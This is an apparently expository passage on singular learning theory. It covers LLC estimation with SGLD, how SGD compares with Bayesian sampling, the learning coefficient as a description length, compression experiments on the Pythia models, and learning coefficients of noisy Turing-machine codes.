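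Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of the adaptive samplers, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, partly because it fails obviously when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate. On an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) in a small language model, the adaptive version gave consistent LLC curves over training, but plain SGLD did not.

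Deep linear networks are also an unusually easy kind of degenerate model. Their λ always equals half the codimension of the set of best settings, where the codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound, and λ can be lower, as with the loss w⁴. The tests therefore don't cover models whose λ is below this bound.

Evidence that the estimates are accurate is weaker for nonlinear networks. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the full dataset at every step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The two methods gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. This suggests that small batches add little error, but both methods use the same formula at the same temperature, so any error from either would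 affect both. Furman and Lau state that accuracy on nonlinear networks can't be verified until mathematicians derive exact values for more of them.

Progress on computing learning coefficients exactly has been slow. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for polynomial models with two parameters, and its results can be used to calibrate samplers. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), general formulas remain largely unknown even for three-layer networks.

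There is no proof that SGLD samples correctly in this setting. Existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for two or more layers its gradient exceeds that limit. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

### Estimates in image and language models

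For practical networks, researchers compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10's small photographs with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower LLC estimate and higher test accuracy, over five random seeds. Most runs reached zero training loss, so that loss could not be used to tell them apart.

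They also trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits and obtained estimates of around 1,000. Taken at face value, these estimates put the complexity penalty λ log n at about 0.18 nats per image for 60,000 images, compared with about 171 under BIC. The estimates are probably somewhat low, though, because the chain ran for 400 steps with η = 0.00001 and γ = 100, and at those settings the spread along a flat direction takes on the order of 1,000 steps to settle.

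Researchers have been most interested in how the LLC changes during training. Furman and Lau tracked it in deep linear networks, where the true value is known, as the networks learned a matrix one rank at a time. Each drop in the loss coincided with a rise in the estimated LLC. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a small language model and of a transformer that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They used the LLC curve to divide training into stages, which coincided with changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure. In the language model, the early stages corresponded to learning which words tend to follow one another, and a later stage corresponded to the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue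 a pattern from earlier in the text.

The title has degeneracy driving development, but the experiments show only that the two change together. Cai's result is also relevant because these estimates come from checkpoints that may not be local minima, which makes it harder to interpret the curve's height as λ. The curve is more reliable for detecting change, since the timing of the stages agreed with independent measurements of what the networks were doing.

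### Does training resemble sampling from the posterior?

An accurate LLC would describe the posterior around a network that training has found, but it would not show whether training tends to find networks with a low LLC. SGLD is gradient descent with added noise, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. This similarity does not make a given network as likely under SGD as under the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that evidence is growing that SGD tends to find singular solutions, although there is little reason in advance to expect this.

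*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that SGD and the Bayesian posterior move through similar sequences of solutions. It studies a small network that has to represent several features in two dimensions. At some of the network's critical points, the features form the corners of a regular polygon. In theory, the posterior moves from one polygon to another as the number of data points grows. SGD runs passed near the same polygons, and their local learning coefficient (LLC) rose as their loss fell. This match was found in a very small model, and it does not show that the same mechanism is at work, because SGD moves through training steps and the posterior through sample sizes.

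In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) trained networks many times on the same data and counted how often SGD arrived at each function, identifying a function by its predictions on a set of test inputs. They also estimated the Bayesian posterior probability of each function. The SGD frequencies and posterior probabilities correlated strongly over many orders of magnitude, with smaller differences that depended on training settings such as batch size. However, they estimated the posterior probabilities using Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks, so that side of the comparison was approximate.

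In the ResNet18 experiments, SGD reached simpler solutions when its noise was stronger, as one would expect if noise helped it find large regions. But a posterior has no learning rate, so if SGD were simply sampling from one, changing the learning rate would not have changed the LLC. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) develops a theory of SGD's long-run behaviour that uses the LLC, partly because the usual models of gradient noise assume quadratic minima. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* treats small learning rates and analytic losses, so networks with activations such as ReLU would need a separate theory.

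Parity functions show that the gap can be very large. Suppose the input is 50 random bits and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in some secret subset of them is odd. There are 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁵. A wrong subset gives the right label half the time, so after 60 examples the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is about 0.001. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on every subset has almost certainly found the right one by then.

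Networks of modest size can compute parities, so a Bayesian learner over network weights can also succeed, though with a larger penalty. If the volume penalty for the right parity were 1,000 nats, the learner could give the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less at most about 1,440 times.

Gradient descent gets almost no information about the subset. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared loss, the only part of a weight's expected gradient that depends on the subset is the correlation between the label and the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Different parities are uncorrelated, so any function's squared correlations with all 2⁵⁰ parities sum to at most its mean square. Averaged over the possible subsets, the useful part of the gradient is therefore at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the derivative's typical size. Sampling noise in a batch of B examples is about 1/√B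 of that size, so detecting the useful part takes around 10¹⁵ examples. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah made this kind of argument in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017).

The obstacle depends on the number of candidate subsets. If the learner knows that the secret subset has three bits, only 19,600 candidates remain and the signal is far stronger. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon have shown that SGD on specially constructed networks can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, so the failure does not occur in every architecture. For an ordinary network and a large secret subset, though, the posterior can put nearly all its weight on a solution that training would not reach in any realistic time, and the learning coefficient does not measure how hard a region is to find.

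## The learning coefficient as a description length

A region of parameter space can have a short description even if it is hard to find. In the parity example, the secret subset takes only 50 bits to write down, one for each input bit. The learning coefficient determines the length of a certain kind of description, and Murfet gave a short argument for this in his discussion with Bushnaq.

### Bits per halving

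By the volume law, the volume of settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor when the multiplicity m is above 1. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by 2^λ. Suppose that you already have a setting with excess loss below ε and want one below ε/2. You have to single out one part in 2^λ of the current region, which takes λ bits. Murfet repeats this step until the tolerance has come down to some smaller value η. That takes log₂(ε/η) halvings, so the whole refinement costs

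λ log₂(ε/η) bits.

With λ = 50, twenty halvings cost 1,000 bits and tighten the tolerance by a factor of about a million.

Each halving of the tolerance need not add a whole number of bits. For the loss w², λ is 1/2, because the tolerance has to halve twice before the interval of allowed values halves once. For w⁴, four halvings add one bit. The logarithmic factor changes these amounts slightly. For w₁²w₂², where λ is 1/2 and m is 2, reducing the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00005 adds 0.41 bits instead of 0.5.

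Furman and Lau also interpret volume as the number of bits needed to specify a setting to within a given error. Suppose two people share a numbered list of random settings from the prior. One looks for the first setting with excess loss below ε and sends the other its number. On average the search ends around position 1/V(ε), and a number of that size takes about log₂(1/V(ε)) bits to write. Each halving of ε pushes the first suitable setting about 2^λ times further down the list, which adds λ bits to its number. With λ = 50, each halving makes the search about 10¹⁵ times longer, so nobody could use this method, but the effort of finding a description doesn't count toward its length.

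Murfet's argument doesn't count the bits needed to specify the starting point. It also shows only that the Kolmogorov complexity of the refined setting, given the starting one, is at most about λ log₂(ε/η). A much shorter program may exist, for instance if a simple rule generates all the weights. And since the volumes that define λ require agreement only on average, the 1,000 bits specify a region rather than one particular function.

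### A two-part code for singular models

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as data compression. In its earliest form, a sender transmits a hypothesis and then the data, encoded with the help of that hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the whole message shortest. The natural length of the data part is the hypothesis's total loss on the data. The length of the hypothesis part is harder to settle because the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another, as Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

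Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau, Murfet and two colleagues settle it by parameter volume in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Their code works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on a network architecture and a tolerance ε. From these they construct the same finite list of distributions, such that every distribution the network can represent is within ε of one on the list, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.
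2. They give each listed distribution a codeword. Its length is the logarithm of the total parameter volume divided by the volume of settings that come within ε of that distribution, so a distribution that many settings approximate gets a short codeword.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, picks the nearest one on the list and transmits its codeword.
4. The sender transmits the data, encoded with the listed distribution.

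The tolerance has to shrink as the data grow. A tolerance of a/n adds about a nats to the data part and shortens the codeword by about λ log a nats, so the best choice is a ≈ λ. This value does not depend on n, so the codeword's length still grows as λ log n.

The redundancy of a code is the number of extra nats it uses compared with a code based on the true distribution. For the two-part code, Urdshals and colleagues prove that it is

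λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The same terms appear in Watanabe's free energy formula. Sending one well-chosen setting therefore makes the message only a bounded amount longer than averaging over the whole posterior would.

A regular model has a simpler code. The sender rounds each parameter to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n, which gives the BIC's penalty for any data source. At a million data points, each parameter takes about 10 bits, enough to distinguish a thousand values, so a regular model with 1,000 parameters needs about 10,000 bits. For a singular model of the same size with λ = 50, the leading term is about 1,000 bits. This matches the refinement example, because reaching a million takes about twenty doublings.

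The theorem assumes independent data points from a distribution that some setting of the network reproduces exactly. It also requires the conditions of Watanabe's theory, a finite set of possible outcomes, and that every outcome has at least some fixed positive probability under every setting. Language models with bounded weights meet the last condition, since their output layer never gives a token zero probability. It is a much stronger assumption that some setting exactly reproduces the distribution of human text. Urdshals and colleagues consider the independence assumption a severe weakness for language and suggest treating each chunk of text that fills the context window as one data point. This roughly matches pretraining but leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

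One step of the construction is approximate. The regions around neighbouring distributions on the list can overlap, and the codewords are then slightly too short. Urdshals and colleagues argue that choosing the list carefully keeps this error small.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Engineers compress networks in cruder ways, most often by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. To connect this with λ, suppose that a grid of spacing h divides up a space of d weights. Each cell has a volume of about h^d. If a cell's volume may be no larger than that of the settings with excess loss below ε, the number of bits per weight is about

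(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

The deep linear network with 20,000 weights and λ = 5,000 needs about 5 bits per weight at a tolerance of one millionth, compared with about 10 for a regular model.

Comparing volumes does not guarantee that a cell fits inside the region, and Urdshals and colleagues present this step as informal. For example, if the loss is w₁² whatever the value of w₂, the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But w₁ needs ½ log₂(1/ε) bits, and a uniform grid uses just as many for w₂, which needs none. Ordinary quantization can therefore need more bits than λ suggests.

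Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed to become unstable. They compressed the model at each checkpoint increasingly hard until its loss had risen by 0.5 nats per token, roughly where the loss curves bent upwards, and used the amount of compression at that point as its score. Other thresholds gave similar curves.

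| Method | Score at the loss threshold | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights to evenly spaced levels, within a range chosen to minimise the loss | Fewest levels | Rises with the LLC; straight-line fits have R² of 0.98 or more over selected checkpoints |
| The same rounding, with the largest weight setting the range | Fewest levels | Rises with the LLC, but straight lines fit less well |
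| Replacing weight matrices in some layers with products of smaller ones (factorization) | Smallest share of parameters kept | Mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Most noise | Mostly falls as the LLC rises, as expected |
| Adding noise of the same size to every weight | Most noise | No simple relation, probably because the weights change in size during training |
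| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | None | No comparison, because the loss curves were too rugged |

An R² of 1 would mean a straight line accounts for all the variation, so the fits for quantization are very close. Urdshals and colleagues regard these fits as an independent check on LLC estimates for large transformers, whose true learning coefficients are unknown.

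The R² values make the check look stronger than it is. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and each line follows a single model through training. The estimated LLC rises with training steps in most of the models, and plotting the quantization score against training steps gives a similar curve. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would therefore correlate with the score. A more demanding test would compare networks trained for equally long but with different LLCs, such as the ResNet18 runs with different learning rates.

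The experiments also don't test the size of λ. Their tolerance of ε = 0.5 is far from the small tolerances that the volume law describes. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so an LLC in the hundreds would mean about a ten-millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model, whereas even three levels take about 1.6 bits per weight. The sampler's restoring force probably accounts for part of this gap. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, a direction whose excess loss is 5w² contributes 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2. The chains were also short, at 100 or 200 steps, and one estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU.

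It is also unclear what the straight lines show, because Urdshals and colleagues describe the LLC as linear in the number of levels in one place and in the number of bits in another. Their formula predicts that it is linear in the number of bits, but over a narrow range of levels the two relations would look much the same.

### A tree of parameter cells

The volume law can also be expressed as a tree, which makes the link with bits easier to see. Troiani and Murfet describe a construction from *Learning coefficients, fractals, and trees in parameter space*, a March 2026 preprint by Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago. The construction starts with a box that contains all the parameter settings, cuts it in half along every axis, and repeats this for each resulting cell indefinitely. The cells form a tree, and each infinite path down the tree converges to a single parameter setting.

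For a threshold t, Hennick and Dellago remove every cell that contains no setting with excess loss below t, along with everything beneath it. The remaining paths have the same total prior probability as the settings with excess loss below t. As t goes to zero, the logarithm of this probability, divided by log t, approaches the learning coefficient λ.

Suppose a single parameter w has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the excess loss is w², and the threshold is 1/256. The loss is below the threshold when w is below 1/16. Specifying that region means halving the interval four times and choosing the left half each time, which takes four bits. The threshold is 1 halved eight times, so the description length is half a bit per halving of the threshold, and this rate is λ. With a loss of w⁴, the region is w below 1/4, which takes two bits, or a quarter of a bit per halving.

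The tree turns a point in a continuous space into a string of binary choices, the form programs take, though it adds no information to the volume law. The tree also makes λ look like a fractal dimension. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020) had already defined the effective dimension of a statistical model by box-counting, which counts the boxes of a given size needed to cover a set. The paper sets the box size to about 1/√n, the precision that n observations justify. *Almost Bayesian* compares the LLC to how quickly the volume of water in a basin shrinks as its surface drops.

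### Descriptions relative to an architecture

Grünwald stresses that a description is always relative to some method of description. Practical MDL scales Solomonoff's approach down to methods less expressive than a programming language, which makes the lengths computable but leaves some regular data incompressible. In the two-part code, the method of description is the network architecture. The sender and receiver both have it before the message starts, so describing it adds nothing to the message length.

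Two architectures can represent the same set of predictions and have different learning coefficients. If all parameters lie between −1 and 1, the models y = ab²x plus noise and y = wx plus noise represent the same predictions. When the true slope is zero, λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The leading terms of their description lengths at a million data points are therefore about 5 bits and 10 bits.

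The invariance theorem limits such differences between two universal Turing machines to the length of an interpreter, however long the data are. There is no such limit for λ in general. In the slope example, the gap is 5 bits at a million data points and 10 bits at a trillion, and it keeps growing with log n.

If a designer built the true distribution into the architecture and left no parameters to learn, λ would be zero and the codeword would have zero length, because all the information would be in the architecture, which the sender and receiver already share. Grünwald gives the digits of π as an example of data with a very short program, but a network that sees only a short window of preceding digits would probably not compress them, whatever its λ.

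The description length also depends on the dataset. Urdshals and colleagues note that a language model uses much of its capacity to memorise text, and that this memorisation may be irrelevant to a particular capability. Preserving that capability could then take far fewer bits than preserving the loss on all the training text.

Encoding the architecture as well would add the length of a program that defines it, which does not grow with n. Troiani and Murfet include this length in the sampler that they place inside Solomonoff's M. The two-part code inspired the sampler's design.

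## Turing machines as points in a continuous space

A neural network's weights do not look like a program, so comparing λ with program length requires an argument. That argument is unnecessary when the statistical model's parameters are the code of a Turing machine. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) built such a model in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, and every program in it has its own learning coefficient.

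### Noisy codes

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head over one square of the tape, and an internal state. Its code is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row specifies the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. A universal Turing machine with this table on its description tape can simulate the machine on any input.

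Clift and colleagues replace each of the three entries in a row with a probability distribution over its possible values. With N symbols and M states, these distributions have N − 1, M − 1 and 2 free parameters, so a row has N + M parameters and the whole code has NM(N + M). Ordinary codes, where every entry has one value with certainty, are the corners of this space. Physics is part of the motivation, because a bit in a real computer's memory fluctuates around an equilibrium, so a stored program is never exactly at a corner.

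Whenever the UTM needs an entry, it draws a fresh sample from that entry's distribution. A single run can therefore mix the instructions of several machines, and the probability of a wrong answer depends on how often the program uses each entry and for what purpose. For example, if an entry is correct with probability 1 − w and a run uses it three times, all three uses are correct with probability (1 − w)³. If the UTM instead drew each entry once and kept the value, a noisy code would be a weighted mixture of ordinary machines.

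The data are inputs paired with correct answers. An answer is the state of the simulated machine, such as "accept" or "reject", after a fixed number of steps t. The probability of each final state is a polynomial in the parameters, so the loss near a correct program is analytic, as Watanabe's theory requires.

At a corner, if the true answers are exactly deterministic and the model errs with probability w, the excess loss is −log(1 − w), which is about w for small w. Such a parameter contributes 1 to λ, twice the usual amount. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) extends the construction and avoids this by mixing a tiny share μ of coin flipping into both the true distribution and the model, which makes the excess loss proportional to w² when w is well below μ. The gradient then vanishes at every ordinary program that solves the problem, and the loss is typically also flat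 to second order in many directions, which is the sense in which programs are singularities.

But the quadratic behaviour only begins once n is well above 1/μ. Murfet and Troiani allow μ to be so small that nobody would notice the noise in an experiment, and such an experiment would also be too small for the asymptotic value of λ to apply.

### Unused code and the upper bound on λ

Clift and colleagues measure a machine's size by the number of table rows it needs, which is the number of states it uses times the number of symbols it uses. For a given problem, let c be the smallest such product among all machines that solve it. Their Theorem 4.1 is

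λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c,

where M and N count all the states and symbols that the UTM allows.

The proof takes the smallest machine that solves the problem. Its runs never reach the rows for unused symbols or states, so those rows can contain any distributions without affecting the answers. Only the other c rows have to stay fixed. Each has M + N parameters, and each parameter adds at most ½ to λ. The ½ relies on the loss being quadratic, so for exactly deterministic data the same argument only gives a bound twice as large.

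If the UTM allows ten symbols and ten states, the code has 100 rows and 2,000 parameters. A regular model of that size would have λ = 1,000. A machine with three symbols and two states needs only six rows, or 120 parameters. If such a machine solves the problem, the other 1,880 parameters are free, so λ is at most 60. This is the continuous counterpart of Bushnaq's counting argument for short programs.

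Clift and colleagues call c the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem. When the task is to print a given string, c equals the usual K up to a constant factor if t is large enough. However, their UTM has a fixed set of symbols and states, so it can simulate only finitely many machines, and this cannot hold for strings that none of those machines can print.

The bound can also be very loose. Naming one of 1,000 states takes about 10 bits, but an entry that can hold any of them has 999 parameters and can add up to 499.5 to λ. Since the theorem gives only an upper bound, a low λ does not imply that a short program exists. Troiani and Murfet's sampler connects the two theories in the opposite direction.

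### Two small experiments

Clift and colleagues estimated λ for two problems. In detectA, the machine must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. The code has three symbols, two states and 30 parameters, so a regular model would have λ = 15. In parityCheck, the machine must accept the string if it has as many As as Bs. This code has four symbols, six states and 240 parameters, so a regular model would have λ = 120.

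They drew noisy codes from the posterior at several temperatures, 1/β, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits parameter settings in proportion to their probability. The average total loss rises roughly linearly with temperature, with slope λ. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Problem | Length of strings | Temperature | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| detectA | 4 to 7 | log 500 | 8.1 (3.5) |
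| detectA | 4 to 7 | log 1000 | 6.5 (2.1) |
| detectA | 4 to 8 | log 500 | 4.6 (1.2) |
| detectA | 4 to 8 | log 1000 | 4.4 (1.1) |
| detectA | 4 to 9 | log 500 | 5.3 (2.4) |
| detectA | 4 to 9 | log 1000 | 4.0 (1.9) |
| detectA | 4 to 10 | log 500 | 3.2 (1.2) |
| detectA | 4 to 10 | log 1000 | 3.4 (1.0) |
| parityCheck | 1 to 5 | log 300 | 4.4 (0.3) |
| parityCheck | 1 to 6 | log 300 | 4.0 (0.4) |
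| parityCheck | 1 to 7 | log 300 | 3.9 (0.3) |

All the estimates are far below the regular values. Those for detectA are also roughly consistent with a bound of (30 − 14)/2 = 8, which Clift and colleagues obtained from a noisy solution with 14 free directions. They describe the estimates as rough and say that accurate ones would need much longer chains.

The parityCheck estimates may describe an incorrect program. About 17.5% of random strings of one to five letters have equal numbers of As and Bs. A code that ignores its input and accepts with that probability has an excess loss of about 0.46 nats per example, or 46 nats on the dataset's 100 examples. Dividing by the temperature, log 300 or about 5.7, reduces this to about 8 nats. At that temperature, each unit of λ lowers the log of a code's posterior weight by about 2.9 nats. A crude code whose λ is three units lower than the exact solution's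 would have a similar share of the posterior, so the estimate could be measuring the crude code.

The same thing could affect detectA, where only 2% to 3% of the strings have no A. That share falls as the strings get longer, which may be why the estimates fall too. Clift and colleagues call such inaccurate but simple regions "siren minima" and suggest that they are partly why gradient-based methods often fail to find programs.

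### Errors as a probe of a program

Theorem 4.1 only distinguishes between rows that a machine uses and rows that it doesn't. Murfet and Troiani show that the shape of the loss also depends on how a program uses its code. They work with a simpler function than the loss,

H(w) = the average over inputs of (probability of a wrong answer)².

With the added noise, H and the excess loss differ by at most a constant factor near a correct program, so they have the same λ and the same flat directions.

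An error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes, is a record of which uses of the code went wrong in a run and which wrong values the UTM received. Let wᵢ be the probability of one particular misread, such as "accept" in place of "reject" in a certain row. The influence function gᵢ(x) is the number of places in a run on input x where that misread, with no other error, changes the answer. For small w, the probability of a wrong answer on x is therefore about

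g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + …

Squaring this and averaging over the inputs gives the Hessian:

½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)],

where E is the average over inputs. Higher derivatives depend in a similar way on the number of fatal combinations of several errors. The Hessian is invertible only if the influence functions are linearly independent, which means that no entry's pattern of effects is a combination of the patterns of the others.

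The formula can show how a program is organised. Suppose a machine sorts its inputs into two groups and then handles each group with separate rows. A misread in one group's rows never affects an input from the other group. The product gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) is then zero on every input when i and j belong to different groups, so the Hessian has a block of zeros there.

### The detectA machine worked through

Murfet and Troiani calculate every influence function for a simple detectA machine. It starts in the state "reject", moves right if it reads a B, and switches to "accept" without moving if it reads an A. They run it for two steps on six equally likely inputs (A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB). Of the 30 possible misreads, only six can change an answer on their own.

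| Probability | Row (symbol, state) | Misread | Inputs affected, with number of fatal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | blank, reject | next state is accept | B (1) |
| w₂ | A, reject | next state is reject | BA (1) |
| w₃ | A, accept | next state is reject | A, AB and AA (1 each) |
| w₄ | B, reject | next state is accept | B (1), BA (1), BB (2) |
| w₅ | B, reject | head stays | BA (2) |
| w₆ | B, reject | head moves left | BA (1) |

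The misread w₂ does no harm on inputs that start with A. Even if the machine stays in "reject" after the first step, the head is still over the same A, so the machine reads it again and accepts. On BA the machine reaches the A only in the last step, so no steps remain to correct the error. w₅ has a count of 2 because the UTM compares the current symbol and state with every row of the table, and draws new samples for each comparison. A wrong symbol can make it miss the correct row, or match a wrong row further down whose instructions replace the correct ones.

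Adding up the table for each input and averaging the squares gives, to second order,

H ≈ (1/6) × [3w₃² + (w₁ + w₄)² + (w₂ + w₄ + 2w₅ + w₆)² + 4w₄²].

There are four squares, so H curves in only four of the 30 directions. Murfet and Troiani call this remarkable, but it is partly due to the choice of inputs. H is an average of six squares, one for each input, so no machine could have more than six curved directions in this test. This machine never gets past the first A, so it treats A, AB and AA identically, which reduces the number to four.

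The six probabilities contribute 6 × ½ = 3 to λ, because keeping H below ε forces each of them below roughly √ε. Their effects cannot cancel inside the parameter space. Raising w₅ and lowering w₂ by twice as much would leave the third square unchanged, but w₂ is a probability that is already zero at the machine's code. Murfet and Troiani note that the two flat directions of this kind point out of the parameter space. Halving the number of curved directions ignores this constraint and gives a λ of 2, which is too low.

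Each of the other 24 misreads causes a wrong output only in combination with another misread. For example, writing B in place of A on input A is harmless by itself, but the machine rejects if the UTM then also misreads the row for B and "accept". Since the probability of two misreads is a product of two small numbers, H stays below ε as long as each of the 24 probabilities is below roughly ε^(1/4). These misreads therefore add at most 24 × ¼ = 6 to the LLC, which is between 3 and 9 for this machine, compared with 15 for a regular model.

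### Simple versus short

A program that tolerates errors pays less for each entry of its code. Murfet and Troiani choose a set of D possible misreads and hold all the other parameters fixed. If the machine still gives the right answer after any C or fewer errors from this set, a wrong answer takes at least C + 1 errors. Its probability is then at most of order w^(C+1), H is at most of order w^(2(C+1)), and

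λ ≤ D / (2(C + 1)).

Without error correction, C is 0 and each parameter can add up to ½ to the learning coefficient. The maximum falls to ¼ if the program still works despite any single error, and to 1/6 if it still works despite any two. In the detectA example, C = 1, so the 24 misreads together add at most 24 × ¼ = 6.

Error correction usually takes extra code. Suppose a program uses 1,000 parameters and each has a misread that is fatal on its own for some input, so that λ is 500. A second program runs the same calculation three times and takes a majority vote. It needs only one copy of the calculation's code because the UTM draws fresh samples each time it uses a row. If the machine keeps the three runs separate, a single error in the calculation spoils only one of them. Suppose the extra rows for repeating the calculation and counting the votes have 100 parameters, all unprotected. Counting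 ½ for each of these and ¼ for each of the original 1,000, as in the detectA example, gives λ ≤ 50 + 250 = 300.

The second program has a longer code and a lower λ. Both programs give the same answers, so their losses are equal on every dataset. At a million data points, the leading terms of the free energy favour the longer program by at least 200 × 13.8, or about 2,760 nats. Solomonoff's M would instead reduce the longer program's weight for every extra bit of code. The longer program would lose its advantage in λ if the voting rows needed more than 500 parameters.

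This example assumes more than Murfet and Troiani prove. Their bound covers only the chosen set of misreads, and they leave open whether adding error correction to a given machine lowers λ on the full space. The gain is limited because the voting rows can fail too, and because no later step can repair an error in the final state that the machine writes. Both kinds of entry have to go into the unprotected part of the sum.

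Two machines that compute the same function can therefore have different learning coefficients λ. For large n, the posterior then concentrates on the one with the lower λ. This bears on whether Bayesian learning can distinguish models that behave alike in training. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. It differs from the usual picture of Bayesian inference, in which only a hypothesis's predictions and prior matter.

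Clift and colleagues found a second detectA machine by sampling. It erases the symbols it reads and moves left after accepting. Murfet and Troiani compare it with the first machine only in the direction of the misread w₂, where λ is ½ for both, so the pair isn't an example of their claim. The claim rests on the general results about unused code and error correction.

### What the geometry depends on

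The loss around a program depends on how the UTM runs it. Murfet and Troiani describe a UTM that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer in a table instead of carrying out the steps. Errors in that part of the code then have no effect, so its structure does not affect the loss. These learning coefficients have no counterpart of the invariance theorem, and Murfet and Troiani consider it unclear what such a theorem could state. Clift and colleagues see a practical use for the freedom to choose the UTM, since adding subroutines to it amounts to providing a higher-level programming language, which could make programs easier to learn.

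The rule for handling noise is also a choice. Both papers derive it by writing the UTM's steps in linear logic, a formal logic that tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption. Several such encodings exist, and a different one could change both which uses of an entry draw separate samples and the resulting influence functions. Murfet and Troiani expect many other ways of making codes continuous to preserve some relation between λ and program length, because unused code will often be free to vary there too. They expect these alternatives to generally lack the finer link between the loss and a program's internal structure.

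Finally, the model runs every machine for the same number of steps, t. Even if two machines halt on every input, the comparison between them may depend on t, however large it is, because the loss near a program also depends on runs with errors, and a run with errors may never halt. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge the fixed t as a limitation. Showing that the posterior gives exponentially little weight to machines that can fail to halt in this way would justify it, but they have not shown this.

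## The learning coefficient inside Solomonoff's distribution

Clift and colleagues turned programs into points of a parameter space. Troiani and Murfet instead turn a whole statistical model, with its parameter space and prior, into one program. Dominance then gives a bound on M's loss in terms of λ.

Troiani and Murfet acknowledge that it is not surprising that a program can imitate a Bayesian learner. The hard part is using the same program for every sample size. A program built for datasets of exactly n points has to contain the number n, which for most n takes about log₂ n bits, or log n nats. The bound would then contain (λ + 1) log n instead of λ log n.

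### A sampler that never sees the data

The program, BayesSampler, takes a description of the model and an endless string of random bits, and it prints simulated data. Ideally it would draw one parameter setting w from the prior and then print data points from p(x|w) forever. But a real number has infinitely many digits, and BayesSampler would never print anything if it drew them all first, so it draws w a few digits at a time.

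It begins with one cell, a box that contains the whole parameter space. For each data point t it does the following:

1. While the cell is too large for data point t, cut it in half along every axis and pick one of the pieces at random, in proportion to its prior probability.
2. Take the centre of the cell as the current setting.
3. Print one data point drawn from the model at that setting.

A cell is small enough if moving from its centre to any other setting inside it changes the log-probability of the t-th data point by at most 1/t². The total change then never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, however long the program runs. A bound of 1/t would be too large, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like log n.

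### Four steps with two parameters

In the example that Troiani and Murfet give, both parameters lie between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior. Each data point is one bit, and the probability of a 1 is (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16, which is always between 1/4 and 3/8. For this model, the side of the cell may be at most 2/t². One possible run goes like this:

| Data point | Cell | Centre | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
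| 1 | The whole square | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.3125 |
| 2 | The upper-right quarter, with side 1/2 | (3/4, 3/4) | 0.3438 |
| 3 | A cell inside that quarter, with side 1/8 | (11/16, 9/16) | 0.3281 |
| 4 | The same cell | (11/16, 9/16) | 0.3281 |

For the second data point, the program picks one of four quarters, each with probability 1/4. For the third, the limit on the cell's side length falls to 2/9, so the program has to subdivide twice. For the fourth, the limit is exactly 1/8, so the program can keep the same cell.

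Suppose the four printed bits are 0100. The probability of this output, averaged over all the cells the program might have picked, is 0.1012. The Bayesian evidence Z₄, which averages exactly over all parameter settings, is 0.1010.

### Why the printed distribution matches the evidence

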